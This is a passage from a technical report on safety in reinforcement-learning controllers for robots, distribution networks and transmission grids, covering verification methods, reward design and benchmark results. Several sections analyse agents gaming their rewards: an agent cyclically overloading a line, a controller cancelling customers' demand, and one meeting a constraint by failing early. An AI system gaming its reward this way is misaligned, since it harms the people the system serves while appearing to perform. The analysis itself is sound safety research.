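The test regions favour ε-retrain because they came from its own stored list, and the retrained agents had practised in similar ones. The results are therefore better evidence that the practice worked than that the robots became safer everywhere. The averages could also be low even if a few policies are bad. With 50 runs, an average of 0.59% could come from 49 policies that never break the rule and one that breaks it in 29.5% of the region.

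Marzari and colleagues also tested policies trained with TRPO on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in several awkward situations. The policy trained with ε-retrain took longer but safer routes where the one trained without it drove straight into a collision. They used the agents that had done best in verification, so the test doesn't show how a typical policy would behave.

### What one region says about a journey

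A violation rate ignores how often the robot visits each state, so it equals the probability of a forbidden action only if the robot is equally likely to be in any state in the region. This is rarely true of a moving robot. Even if it were, a small rate could still produce violations on many journeys. Suppose a journey includes 100 decisions in region 3, each in a state drawn uniformly and independently from the region. About 45% of journeys would include at least one forbidden action at PPO's rate of 0.59%, compared with about 20% at the retrained policy's rate of 0.22%.

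The rates also don't cover the rest of the robot's journey. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a region spans a range of 0.05 for each input. If all 22 inputs run from 0 to 1, that region is about 2 parts in 10²⁹ of the whole space. Most of that space is sensor readings that no real room could produce, but three regions still can't represent everything the robot might meet.

To prove that a robot obeys throughout a journey, the designer must show that the violation rate is zero in every region the robot can reach. Identifying those regions requires including the environment in the calculation.

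### A good score and a basic mistake

Aurora is a network-congestion controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, using recent measurements of delay and lost data. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it and found it competitive with the best existing methods, even with fairly limited training.

Yet Aurora sometimes makes basic mistakes. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) describe how it may send data faster when the network is already congested, or slow down when most of the capacity is unused. The average score can stay high despite such mistakes if they are rare or lightly penalised.

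Carmel and Katz trained a decision tree on about 22,000 decisions, labelled as good or bad, to recognise cases in which Aurora slowed down under nearly perfect conditions. They then retrained Aurora, lowering the reward whenever the tree flagged a decision. This cut the share of bad decisions by around 60% without reducing performance. The same method cut bad decisions by 89% for a traffic-light controller that sometimes gave a green light to empty lanes while others were jammed. It cut them by 93% for an agent playing the game Snake, which sometimes turned away from an apple for no reason, though the agent's average reward fell by about 1.5%.

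Carmel and Katz present such errors mainly as a problem with rewards. But for Aurora and the traffic lights, the retrained agents made fewer mistakes and performed at least as well, so the original reward didn't require those mistakes. This suggests that the learning was also at fault. Both retrained systems still made some of these mistakes, and the reductions were measured in test runs, which can't prove how the agents would behave in situations the tests didn't include.

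### Proofs about whole runs

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes how to prove that Aurora obeys a rule over runs of any length. One of the paper's rules is that Aurora must not reduce its sending rate when it observes no data loss and almost no delay.

An older approach, bounded model checking, checks several decisions in sequence. Each decision and every possible response from the environment determine the inputs to the next decision, so checking ten steps is like verifying a much larger network. This can find a breach within ten steps of the start, but it can't rule out a later one.

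Amir and colleagues use *k-induction* instead. The verifier looks for a sequence of *k* steps that ends in a breach, starting from any state, even one that no real run can reach. If no such sequence exists and the opening steps of every run are also safe, no run of any length can break the rule. The earlier argument about the cart on a flat road was an example with *k* = 1, because one step from any permitted speed leads to another permitted speed.

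If the verifier finds a sequence, it may be a false alarm, because the sequence could begin in a state that never occurs. The verifier then has to try a larger *k*, which takes more computation. Aurora's inputs help rule out many sequences, because consecutive states share all their measurements except the oldest and the newest.

Amir and colleagues used these techniques to prove properties that earlier tools could not, for a video-streaming controller, a job scheduler and Aurora. They chose these systems partly because the networks were of moderate size and each input had a clear meaning. They said in 2021 that verification tools in general couldn't handle industrial networks with millions of parameters.

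### Policies with memory

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from one step to the next, so it can act differently in the same place depending on what happened earlier. To verify its action in a given place, a designer must know which hidden states the network could have when the agent gets there.

Giving each number in the hidden state its own interval is imprecise because it allows combinations that can never occur. Suppose a robot's memory has two numbers, one near 1 if it came from the left and the other near 1 if it came from the right. If both intervals are [0, 1], both numbers can be near 1, as if the robot had come from both sides. If the policy would break the rule in that state, the verifier reports a fault that could never happen.

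In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Marzari and Marchesini propose a way to filter out such memories. They record the hidden states that arise in each location during training and train a classifier to recognise them. They then draw random hidden states, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how often the policy takes a forbidden action.

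They tested it on robots that had to avoid obstacles on a grid and on pairs of robots that had to push a box together:

| Task | Numbers in hidden state | Violation rate, exact method with the filter | Violation rate, sampling with the filter | Violation rate, sampling without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 1.43% | 1.42% | 23.87% |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% | 13.37% | 21.24% |
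| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | no answer in 45 minutes | 0.79% | 4.94% |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | not applicable | 1.18% | not reported |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | not applicable | 1.73% | not reported |

Without the filter, most of the violations reported on the smallest grid were false alarms. The exact method took over 17 minutes on the 8×8 grid, while filtered sampling took under 0.05 seconds on every task, excluding the time to train the classifier. The policies for the 8×8 grid had performed well in training, yet they chose an action leading to a collision for about 13% of the memories tested.

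The margin of error matters when the rate is low. For the 16×16 grid, the estimate is stated to be within 2.61 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. Halving the margin takes about four times as many samples. Marzari and Marchesini calculate that, at the confidence level in their example, limiting the sampling error to 2 percentage points takes about 10,400 samples, and limiting it to 0.1 points takes about 4.1 million.

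The guarantee also depends on the classifier. If a possible history never occurred in training, the classifier may reject the memory that results from it, and verification would then miss any mistake the policy makes with that memory. The method currently covers only tasks with discrete states, observations and actions.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Checking a single decision is the most mature part of the field, according to the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues. Several tools can do this for ordinary networks without a model of the environment. The survey's benchmarks include controllers for aircraft, a simulated lunar lander and a cart that balances a pole, all of which use fully connected networks.

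Finding every unsafe state is much harder. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters). Three approximate methods took 0.3 to 12.8 seconds but found only about 90% of the unsafe region. For the lunar lander and the pole-balancing cart, they found 75% to 77%. A shield built from these approximate results would leave out up to a quarter of the unsafe states.

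Only three of the methods in the survey's main table cover more than one step, and researchers have no standard benchmark for comparing them. Most multi-step methods need a known or closely approximated model of the environment. Over-estimation also builds up, because the verifier starts each step from a set of states that is already too large. The cart example needed four pieces for one decision, but a verifier that follows a robot for hundreds of decisions may have to split the region repeatedly.

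Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, bring further difficulties for verification. They use operations such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions and isn't made of the straight-line pieces that many verifiers rely on. They can also take histories of varying length as input, so there is no fixed list of intervals to start from. The survey leaves verifying such policies as an open problem.

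## Do learned controllers keep local power networks within limits?

In simulation, learned controllers often keep local power networks within their limits better than simple rules do. They do best when they are also rewarded for staying within the limits. The tests measure how often the controllers break a limit, and a low rate does not guarantee that they will always stay within it.

### Voltage and current

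A *distribution network* carries electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid to homes and businesses. Most branch out from a substation like a tree, and engineers call each connection point a *bus*.

Appliances need a supply close to their rated voltage, because low voltage can stall motors and high voltage can damage electronics. Britain's Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 set the limits for a 230-volt supply at 6% below and 10% above that figure, or about 216 and 253 volts. Researchers usually express voltage in *per unit*, where 1 is the nominal voltage. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a band of 0.95 to 1.05 and describes a 5% deviation as usually allowed. Lines also have a thermal limit, because current heats them. A line loading of 1.04 means the line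 is carrying 4% more than that limit.

Voltage falls along a line as power flows away from the substation, and rises when power flows back. *PowerZooJax* uses standard equations that, for small changes, reduce to

$$v_{\text{street}}\approx v_{\text{substation}}-(rP+xQ)$$

Here *P* is the power flowing towards the street, and *r* and *x* describe the line. *Q* is *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the network and its equipment without doing useful work.

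Suppose *r* and *x* are both 0.05 and the substation voltage is 1. In the evening the street draws 1.2 units of power, and its voltage drops to 0.94. At midday its solar panels send 1.2 units back, and the voltage rises to 1.06. Both voltages are outside the band. Reducing the substation voltage to 0.98 would lower the midday voltage to 1.04, but it would also lower the evening voltage to 0.92, so no single setting works for the whole day.

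Solar panels connect to the network through *inverters*, which can also absorb or supply reactive power. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how this helps bring the voltage back towards its nominal value. If the street's inverters absorb 0.4 units at midday, the voltage falls from 1.06 to 1.04. But the energy lost in the line is roughly proportional to *P*² + *Q*², so losses rise by 11%.

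Batteries can store the midday surplus and release it in the evening, but a battery that is full by eleven has no room left at noon, so the controller has to plan ahead. Many batteries charging at the same time can also overload a line.

### Losses and breaches in one number

Henry and Ernst (2021) built *Gym-ANM*, a framework for training controllers on simulated distribution networks. The task is *active network management*, which means adjusting generators, loads and batteries to prevent problems such as overloads while wasting as little energy as possible.

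Marzari and colleagues used one such network, with renewable and fossil-fuel generators and three loads. The agent receives 18 numbers, including the power flowing in or out of each device, the battery's charge and the most each generator could produce. It chooses six numbers that set power injections and how much of the renewable generators' available output to *curtail*, or give up.

The reward in the framework is

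$$r=-(\Delta E+\lambda\phi)$$

where Δ*E* is the energy lost during the step, φ is a penalty for breaking operating limits and λ is a fixed weight. Losses include curtailed energy as well as energy lost in lines and batteries. (Marzari and colleagues also list generation cost as a deduction, but Henry and Ernst's formula has no separate term for it.)

Every line loses some energy, so even a perfect agent has a negative return, which makes the return hard to interpret. Suppose a wind farm could produce 10 units, but a line would overload if it carried them all. One agent curtails 2 units and loses 1 in the lines, for a reward of −3. Another curtails nothing, loses 1.5 in the lines and overloads one of them, with φ = 0.015. If λ is 100, its reward is also −3. Telling the two agents apart requires a separate count of breaches.

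Raising λ to 200 would lower the second reward to −4.5, so the agent would earn more by curtailing. But the framework also clips rewards to a fixed range. If the lowest possible reward is −100, a breach with a weighted penalty of 5,000 earns the same reward as one with a penalty of 150. The agent then gets no immediate reward for making a severe breach less severe.

Henry and Ernst report that PPO and SAC performed well on a small introductory network. They compared both algorithms with model predictive control, which uses a known model of the network to plan several steps ahead and replans at every step.

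### Practising on an unstable grid

Marzari and colleagues separately counted the steps on which the agent broke an operating limit. For each breach, they also subtracted a small extra penalty from the reward. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without ε-retrain, which restarts some episodes near past breaches. The agents trained with ε-retrain broke limits on notably fewer steps and needed less training.

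With Lagrange multipliers, ε-retrain instead increased the share of training steps that breached the constraint, from 0.44 to 0.59 with PPO and from 0.58 to 0.79 with TRPO. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to retraining the agent while the grid is unstable.

The running robots, by contrast, broke the constraint less often with ε-retrain. This may be because a robot that restarts slightly over the speed limit can slow down within a few steps. An agent that restarts just before an overload may have no action that quickly reduces the load on the line, since it doesn't control how much electricity people use. The restarts would then cause additional breaches.

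ε-retrain looks better when judged by the final policies. Marzari and colleagues say that the ε-retrain agents learned to manage the grid effectively over time, while the plain Lagrangian agents failed to solve the problem efficiently.

All the Lagrangian agents met the cost threshold by the end, but Marzari and colleagues had set it at 350 after seeing how the unconstrained agents performed, so meeting it is weak evidence that the network would be safe. A threshold based on how long a line can stand an overload, like the ten-minute rule described earlier, would be more informative. They also formally verified only the navigation robots, so they have no proven violation rates for the grid.

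### The shape of the voltage penalty

Wang and colleagues treated each solar inverter as a separate agent. They tested seven learning algorithms on three simulated networks with 6 to 38 agents, using real public data. They chose voltage control partly because a failure there is less serious than in other parts of a power system, where they consider the lack of guarantees unacceptable.

One conventional method, *optimal power flow*, calculates the best settings for the whole network, but it needs an accurate model and can be too slow for rapid changes. Another, *droop control*, sets each inverter's reactive power by a fixed rule based on its own voltage, which is fast but ignores the rest of the network. A learned controller could be fast and still take account of other buses, so the agents in each region share their measurements.

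Each agent chooses a number *a*, and its inverter's reactive power is

$$q=a\sqrt{s^2-p^2}$$

where *s* is the inverter's rating and *p* is the solar power it is producing. An inverter with a rating of 5 can handle 3 units of reactive power while it produces 4 units of solar power, but none while it produces 5. It can therefore help least in full sun, when the voltage is likely to be highest. As long as *a* stays between −1 and 1, the formula ensures that the inverter never exceeds its rating, whatever the neural network outputs.

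The voltage has no such protection. It depends on the reward, which all the agents share:

$$r=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(v_i)-\alpha\,\overline{|q|}$$

Here *N* is the number of buses, ℓ is a penalty that depends on the voltage at each bus, and the last term is the average amount of reactive power multiplied by a weight α. Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that the choice of ℓ matters.

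A simple calculation helps explain why. Take a network of 33 buses, and ignore reactive power. In one case, a single bus is at 1.06 and the others are at exactly 1. In the other, all 33 are at 1.01. The table gives the average penalty for three possible choices of ℓ:

| Voltage penalty | One bus at 1.06 | All buses at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 1 | 0.0018 | 0.0100 |
| Square of that distance | 0.000109 | 0.000100 |
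| Distance outside 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.0003 | 0 |

With the plain distance, the network that breaks the limit scores much better. Squaring the distance gives large deviations more weight, but only just reverses the order. If all the buses in the other network were at 1.011 instead of 1.01, the network that breaks the limit would score better again. Only the penalty that starts at the edge of the band gives a perfect score to every network within it.

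That penalty gives the agents no reason to keep the voltage below the limit by a safe margin, and they earn reward for using less reactive power. The best policy may be to let the voltage rise to exactly 1.05, and it then exceeds the limit when a cloud moves off the solar panels.

Wang and colleagues propose a bowl-shaped penalty, shallow near the target voltage and steep further out. This shape can give the agents some reason to keep a margin from the limits without making them use much reactive power to correct tiny deviations. Because the penalty is averaged across buses, the agents can still offset a breach at one bus with better voltages at others.

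### When saving energy also protects the voltage

One of the tasks in *PowerZooJax* uses a network of 33 buses with six flexible loads. Every half hour, one agent decides how much of their demand to cancel and how much to postpone by up to two hours. The reward is the negative of the energy lost in the lines, and the voltage should stay between 0.94 and 1.06. The table shows averages over five training runs, each tested on 50 days. The benchmark's voltage figures have been converted to daily totals, where one breach means one bus outside the band for one half-hour step.

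| Controller | Energy lost per day (MWh) | Voltage breaches per day |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.94 | 0.02 |
| Sauté PPO | 1.94 | 0.14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.41 | 0.8 |
| SAC | 2.32 | 2.6 |
| Droop control | 2.86 | 3.4 |
| No control | 2.89 | 9.9 |

Plain PPO, whose reward doesn't include voltage, had the fewest breaches, about one every two months. The earlier conflict between reducing losses and controlling voltage didn't appear here. The network has loads but no solar panels, so the main danger is low voltage in the evening. If the street in the earlier example cuts its demand from 1.2 to 0.9 units, its losses fall by 44% and its voltage rises from 0.94 to 0.955.

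The PPO agent kept the voltage up by cancelling roughly 17 MWh of customers' demand per day and postponing another 11 MWh, and it saved less than 1 MWh of losses. The reward did not penalise cancelling demand, so the only restraint was a cap on how much of each load the agent could cut. Most network operators would probably reject this trade-off. Keeping the voltage up might be much harder for a controller that had to serve the demand.

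PPO-Lagrangian had a signal about voltage but did worse on both measures. *PowerZooJax* suggests that breaches soon became too rare to guide the multiplier, and the agent settled on cautious behaviour that saved little energy. The threshold of zero may also have contributed, because the cost can't be negative and the update rule described earlier could therefore raise the multiplier but never lower it. PPO-Lagrangian also differed from plain PPO in some details, such as how the network's output becomes an action. But Sauté PPO, which adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state, shared those details and did almost as well as plain PPO.

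A larger task has 141 buses and 12 agents, which control four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. Each agent sees the voltages at its own bus and four nearby ones, plus the lowest, highest and average voltage in the network. One version of the training subtracted a voltage penalty with a weight of 4 from the reward, and another used a weight of 8. The results were practically identical, because in ordinary conditions the voltage stayed within the band even with no control, so there was almost nothing to penalise.

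To show differences between the controllers, the benchmark's designers tested them with a narrower voltage band of 0.96 to 1.04. Without control, the network breached this band in 8.7 of the day's 48 half-hour steps on average. Droop control reduced this to 6.0 and both penalised versions to 4.9, while the version with a Lagrange multiplier reduced it only to 7.9. The penalised agents had not trained on the narrower band, but they had learned to save energy by coordinating reactive power, which also improved the voltage.

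These tests provide no evidence about how the agents would handle a midday surplus of solar power. Every breach came from low voltage, and the highest voltage at any bus was 1.000 in every test, even after the designers doubled the solar capacity.

Lagrange multipliers are more useful when obeying a limit reduces reward. On a transmission grid in the same benchmark, where lower operating costs mean higher reward, PPO overloaded a line in 36% of steps. PPO-Lagrangian cut this to 6% but more than doubled the operating cost.

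### Stability by design

A designer can get a firmer assurance by restricting what the learned controller is able to do. Take a single inverter that measures its voltage at regular intervals. Let *e* be the difference between the voltage and 1, and let *g*(*e*) be how much more reactive power the inverter absorbs after each reading. If each extra unit lowers the voltage by *x*, then

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-x\,g(e_t)$$

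With the simplest rule, *g*(*e*) = *ke*, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − *xk*. Suppose *x* is 0.05 and the voltage starts at 1.06. If *k* is 10, the difference halves at each step, so the voltage goes to 1.03, then 1.015, and continues towards 1. If *k* is 50, the inverter overcorrects, so the voltage goes to 0.91, then 1.135, and the swings keep growing.

A neural network can replace the straight line. The difference always shrinks if *g*(0) = 0 and, at every other value of *e*,

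$$0<\frac{g(e)}{e}<\frac{2}{x}$$

The lower limit means the inverter always pushes the voltage in the right direction, and the upper limit stops it from overcorrecting. With *x* at 0.05, the upper limit is 40. A designer can build the network so that its output is 0 at *e* = 0 and its slope stays between 0 and 40. Training can then produce any curve that meets these conditions, such as one that responds gently to small deviations and strongly to large ones. The voltage settles with any such curve, so the guarantee holds during and after training, and nobody has to verify the finished network.

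The proof assumes that the designer knows the largest value *x* can take and that the voltage responds in proportion to reactive power, which is only approximately true. It also assumes that the inverter has enough capacity. To bring the voltage from 1.06 down to 1, the inverter has to absorb 1.2 units in total. If it can absorb only 0.1, the voltage stays at 1.055, which is stable but outside the band.

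Inverters on the same network also affect each other's voltage. Two inverters at one bus, each with a slope of 30, are within the limit of 40 individually, but together they respond like one inverter with a slope of 60 and make the voltage unstable. The designer therefore has to set the limits for the whole network, and change them when somebody installs another inverter.

*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024), which models the voltage limits as explicit constraints, cites two related methods for learned voltage control, one that constrains learning for stability and another that adds a safety layer. Stability alone doesn't keep the voltage within the band at every moment. In the example with *k* = 10, the voltage is too high until the inverter responds to its first reading, and each sudden change in sunshine or demand can push the voltage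 out of the band again.

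## Do learned controllers keep transmission grids within limits?

Learned controllers do not yet keep transmission grids reliably within limits, even in simulation. On a small simulated grid, one learned controller kept the power on for almost a month with help from a simple rule. On larger grids, learned controllers typically failed within about a week. A controller can also repeatedly overload lines while keeping the power on.

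### How one lost line can cause a blackout

A transmission grid carries power over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts. Unlike local networks, which branch like a tree, it is a mesh, so power usually has several routes to the same place. Operators can't choose the route directly, because physics determines how the flow divides between the lines (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Too much current heats a line until it sags towards the ground or damages equipment, so disconnecting the line is often better than letting it overheat.

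Suppose a city draws 120 units of power over two lines, each with a thermal limit of 100. The longer line resists the flow three times as much as the shorter one, so the shorter line carries 90 units and the longer one carries 30. Their loadings are 0.9 and 0.3, both within limits.

If a storm disconnects the short line, all 120 units move to the long line and its loading rises to 1.2. Unless somebody reduces that load, the long line disconnects too and the city loses power. This is a small *cascading outage*, in which one failure overloads other lines and makes them fail. The city has also become an *island*, a part of the grid with no connection to the rest.

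To prevent this, operators normally follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any single component. Either of the city's lines may have to carry the whole flow alone, so the total can't exceed 100 units. The original flow of 120 units was within both lines' thermal limits but broke the N-1 rule.

### Changing generation and switching connections

In the evening, the city's demand rises to 160 units. The short line now carries 120 and the long line 40, so the short line has a loading of 1.2.

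One remedy is to change where the power comes from, either by *redispatching* power stations, which means changing their planned output, or by curtailing wind and solar power. If a power station inside the city produces 40 units, the lines carry only 120 between them and their loadings return to 0.9 and 0.3. These changes can be expensive, because operators may have to pay for extra fuel and compensate the owners of renewable generators.

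The other remedy is to change the grid's connections, or *topology*. Operators can do this by splitting a substation, where lines, generators and loads connect to metal bars called busbars. If they attach the short line and half of the city to one busbar, and the long line and the other half to another, each line carries 80 units. Disconnecting the short line would instead make things worse, because the long line would then carry all 160 units.

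Splitting a substation costs almost nothing because it only takes a remote switch, though engineers disagree about how often they can do this without wearing out the equipment. Splitting can also leave the grid more fragile, since losing either line afterwards cuts off half the city at once. Redispatching 40 units doesn't satisfy the N-1 rule either, because losing the short line would again leave the long line at 1.2. To satisfy it, the power station would have to produce 60 units.

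Redispatching requires one number for each generator, whereas the number of ways to split a substation grows exponentially with its number of components. A substation with two busbars and seven components has 2⁷ = 128 assignments, but only 64 different layouts, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. With 17 components, there are 65,536 layouts. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that existing optimisation methods scale poorly to such problems, and operators often rely on experience. Researchers therefore hope a learned controller could find cheap solutions that operators miss.

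### A reward for keeping the grid running

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a standard set of tests for these controllers, developed with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany. The tests run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French operator RTE. An episode lasts up to a month, and the agent acts every five minutes. It switches connections in some tasks and changes generation in others. The easiest switching tasks have 50 preselected actions, and the hardest have more than 73,000.

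The simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. The episode ends if generation fails to meet demand or part of the grid becomes an island. The reward is

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{survive}}+\beta R_{\text{overload}}+\eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The survival term rewards the agent for each step that the grid keeps running. The overload term adds up the spare capacity on all the lines, counting an overload as negative spare capacity, and normally includes a fixed penalty for each disconnected line. The cost term is zero or negative and covers redispatching and lost energy. Marchesini and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each term. They settled on 0.1 for survival, 0.3 for overloads, and either 0.3 for cost when the agent switches connections or 0.6 when it changes generation.

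Because the overload term is a sum, spare capacity on one line can offset an overload on another. The table shows the reward for the city's evening demand of 160 units, assuming that the overload term is the average share of spare capacity on the two lines and that running the city's power station has a cost term of −0.15. It leaves out energy losses and the survival term, which is the same in every row.

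| Choice | Loading of short line | Loading of long line | Overload term | Cost term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Split the substation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Run the power station | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.03 |

The agent receives the same reward whether it leaves the short line overloaded or splits the substation. If it can only change generation, it receives more reward by leaving the line overloaded.

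The agent can't do this for long, because the short line would disconnect after more than two steps and the long line would soon follow. But it could overload the short line for two steps, run the power station for one, and repeat, if the power station can change its output quickly enough. The average reward would be 0.05, still more than the 0.03 for running the power station all the time. Over a month of 8,064 steps, the line would be overloaded for 5,376 of them and never disconnect.

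### Separate costs for blackouts and overloads

*RL2Grid* also includes versions of the switching tasks with a constraint. One constraint covers lost load and islands. At step *t*, let *P*<sub>G,t</sub> be the total power generated, *P*<sub>D,t</sub> the total demand and *N*<sub>I,t</sub> the number of islands. The cost is

$$C_{\text{LSI}}(t)=\mathbf{1}\left(P_{G,t}<P_{D,t}\right)+\mathbf{1}\left(N_{I,t}>0\right)$$

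where each **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The total over an episode must be zero.

The other constraint covers overloaded lines. Let *F*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the flow on line ℓ, let *F*<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>max</sup> be its thermal limit, and let *D*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be 1 if the simulator has disconnected the line because of an overload. The cost and its limit are

$$C_{\text{TLO}}(t)=\sum_{\ell}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(F_{\ell,t}>F_{\ell}^{\max}\right)+D_{\ell,t}\right],\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}C_{\text{TLO}}(t)<\tau$$

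where τ is a fixed threshold. Lines that are out for planned maintenance or because of a simulated storm don't count. The agent that overloads the city's short line for two steps out of three would have an overload cost of 5,376 and a lost-load cost of zero, so the overload cost detects behaviour that the reward encourages.

The paper's main text sets the lost-load threshold at zero, but an appendix sets it at 50 and the overload threshold at zero. The appendix probably has the two values swapped, because an episode ends at the first blackout or island. Its lost-load cost therefore can't exceed 2, and a threshold of 50 would have no effect.

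Neither constraint covers the N-1 rule. The city drawing 120 units over two healthy lines satisfies both, even though losing one line could cause a blackout. Some *RL2Grid* tasks disconnect lines at random, but this is a much weaker test than checking every possible failure. If a grid has 59 lines and can't survive the loss of one particular line, a single random failure misses the weakness 98% of the time. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks check failures exhaustively or use an adversary tailored to each controller.

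### How long the grid stayed up

*RL2Grid* reports how much of the month each agent kept the grid running. The table gives PPO's results when it switched connections, using the easiest set of 50 actions. Each figure is an average over five runs, taken near the end of training.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO with a do-nothing rule | PPO with a recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
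| 36 substations, with random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with random failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The do-nothing rule lets the agent act only when at least one line reaches 95% of its limit. The recovery rule does the same but also uses quiet periods to restore the original connections, one substation at a time. Both rules prevent needless switching. The do-nothing rule helped deep Q-networks even more than PPO, raising the Q-networks' survival on the smallest grid from 0.07 to 0.86.

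However, the do-nothing rule does not account for the N-1 rule. When the city draws 120 units, its lines are at 0.9 and 0.3 of their limits, so the controller does nothing, although losing the short line would overload the long one.

A survival rate of 0.99 also doesn't mean that lines were within their limits 99% of the time. Agents trained without constraints still broke the overload constraint. Grid2Op itself handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so these tests provide no evidence about whether a learned controller could keep those within limits.

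On the grid with 36 substations, plain PPO lasted less than two days on average. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in which several agents each control part of a grid, discusses why larger grids are so much harder. With tens of thousands of options, useful sequences of switching actions become extremely rare, and an action that relieves one line may overload another far away. Some mistakes are also hard to undo, because a substation or line can't be switched again until a waiting period has passed.

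The discount factor may make this worse. *RL2Grid* used 0.9, the best of the three values it tested. At that value, a blackout one hour away counts 28% as much as an immediate one, and a blackout three hours away counts 2% as much. An agent therefore gains little by preparing in the early afternoon for an evening peak.

Results were better when agents changed generation. In *RL2Grid*, PPO had survived for only 0.18 to 0.25 of each episode on the largest grids this way. The follow-up used a simpler reward, 1 minus the average line loading, and added a rule that reconnects lines where possible and otherwise takes no action while the grid is healthy. On a grid with 118 substations and two years of test data, PPO then survived for 0.67 of each episode, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing and 0.34 for the rule alone. These episodes lasted only a week, so 0.67 is less than five days.

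### Why constraints made the agents worse

*RL2Grid* tested constrained training only on the smallest grid, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. These agents failed to control the grid effectively and often exceeded their cost thresholds. They also overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without constraints.

Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constraints made it harder for the agents to learn to run the grid at all. This is plausible, since an agent that can't run the grid can't avoid overloads either, but they did not test the hypothesis separately.

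The lost-load constraint gives two further reasons to expect trouble. With a threshold of zero, its multiplier can never fall, as in the local network with the zero voltage threshold. The total cost also doesn't reward gradual progress, because a blackout in the first hour gives the same total as the same kind of blackout on the last day. Discounting gives the agent some credit for delaying a blackout, but at a discount factor of 0.9 this credit covers only the next few hours.

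The follow-up's agents kept constraint violations low but did not keep the grid running, so its description of its constraint results as "promising" doesn't necessarily contradict *RL2Grid*. The table gives survival rates on the smallest grid over two years of test data. MAPPO is a version of PPO for several agents that share information during training.

| Controller | No constraint | Lost-load constraint | Overload constraint |
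|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| PPO | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Doing nothing | 0.18 | – | – |

Compared with doing nothing, three of the four constrained controllers did much worse and the fourth did about the same. With the overload constraint, PPO kept the grid running for about seven hours on average.

A short episode also makes the overload constraint easier to satisfy. If one line is overloaded in a tenth of all steps, the total is 806 over a full month but only 8 over seven hours. A controller could therefore meet the threshold partly by failing early, much like the agent that crashes the grid to avoid further penalties. Dividing the total by the number of steps survived would show whether the lines were safer. A designer would still need to report survival too, because a controller could have few overloads per step and then black out the grid.

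These results show that adding a correct cost function to a task the agent can barely perform may leave the agent both unsafe and poor at the task. They don't show that constraints are useless for transmission grids, because both benchmarks tested only standard Lagrangian methods and *RL2Grid* limited each training run to 48 hours.

### A shield that looks five minutes ahead

Another option is a shield. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, uses one that simulates the proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if it would push any line's loading above a limit. The check is

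$$\max_{\ell}\hat\rho_{\ell}\le\rho_{\max}$$

where ρ̂<sub>ℓ</sub> is the predicted loading of line ℓ. Unlike the overload term in *RL2Grid*'s reward, this check doesn't let spare capacity on one line offset an overload on another.

Malik compared PPO, PPO with the shield, and a two-layer controller on a small grid with 14 substations. In the two-layer controller, a learned policy chooses a general goal for the grid's connections and a lower layer carries it out. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The normal tests used 30 episodes, and the tests with a forced line outage used 20.

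| Conditions | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | PPO | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal | PPO with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Normal | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Line outage | PPO | 50.35 | 1.21 | – |
| Line outage | PPO with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Two-layer controller with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

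The gain in normal conditions could be due to luck. An average of 187.6 steps over 30 episodes could come from only two early failures, and an average of 164.3 from six. Malik gives only averages, so the number of failures is unknown. An average peak loading of 0.89 could also include episodes where a line went well over its limit.

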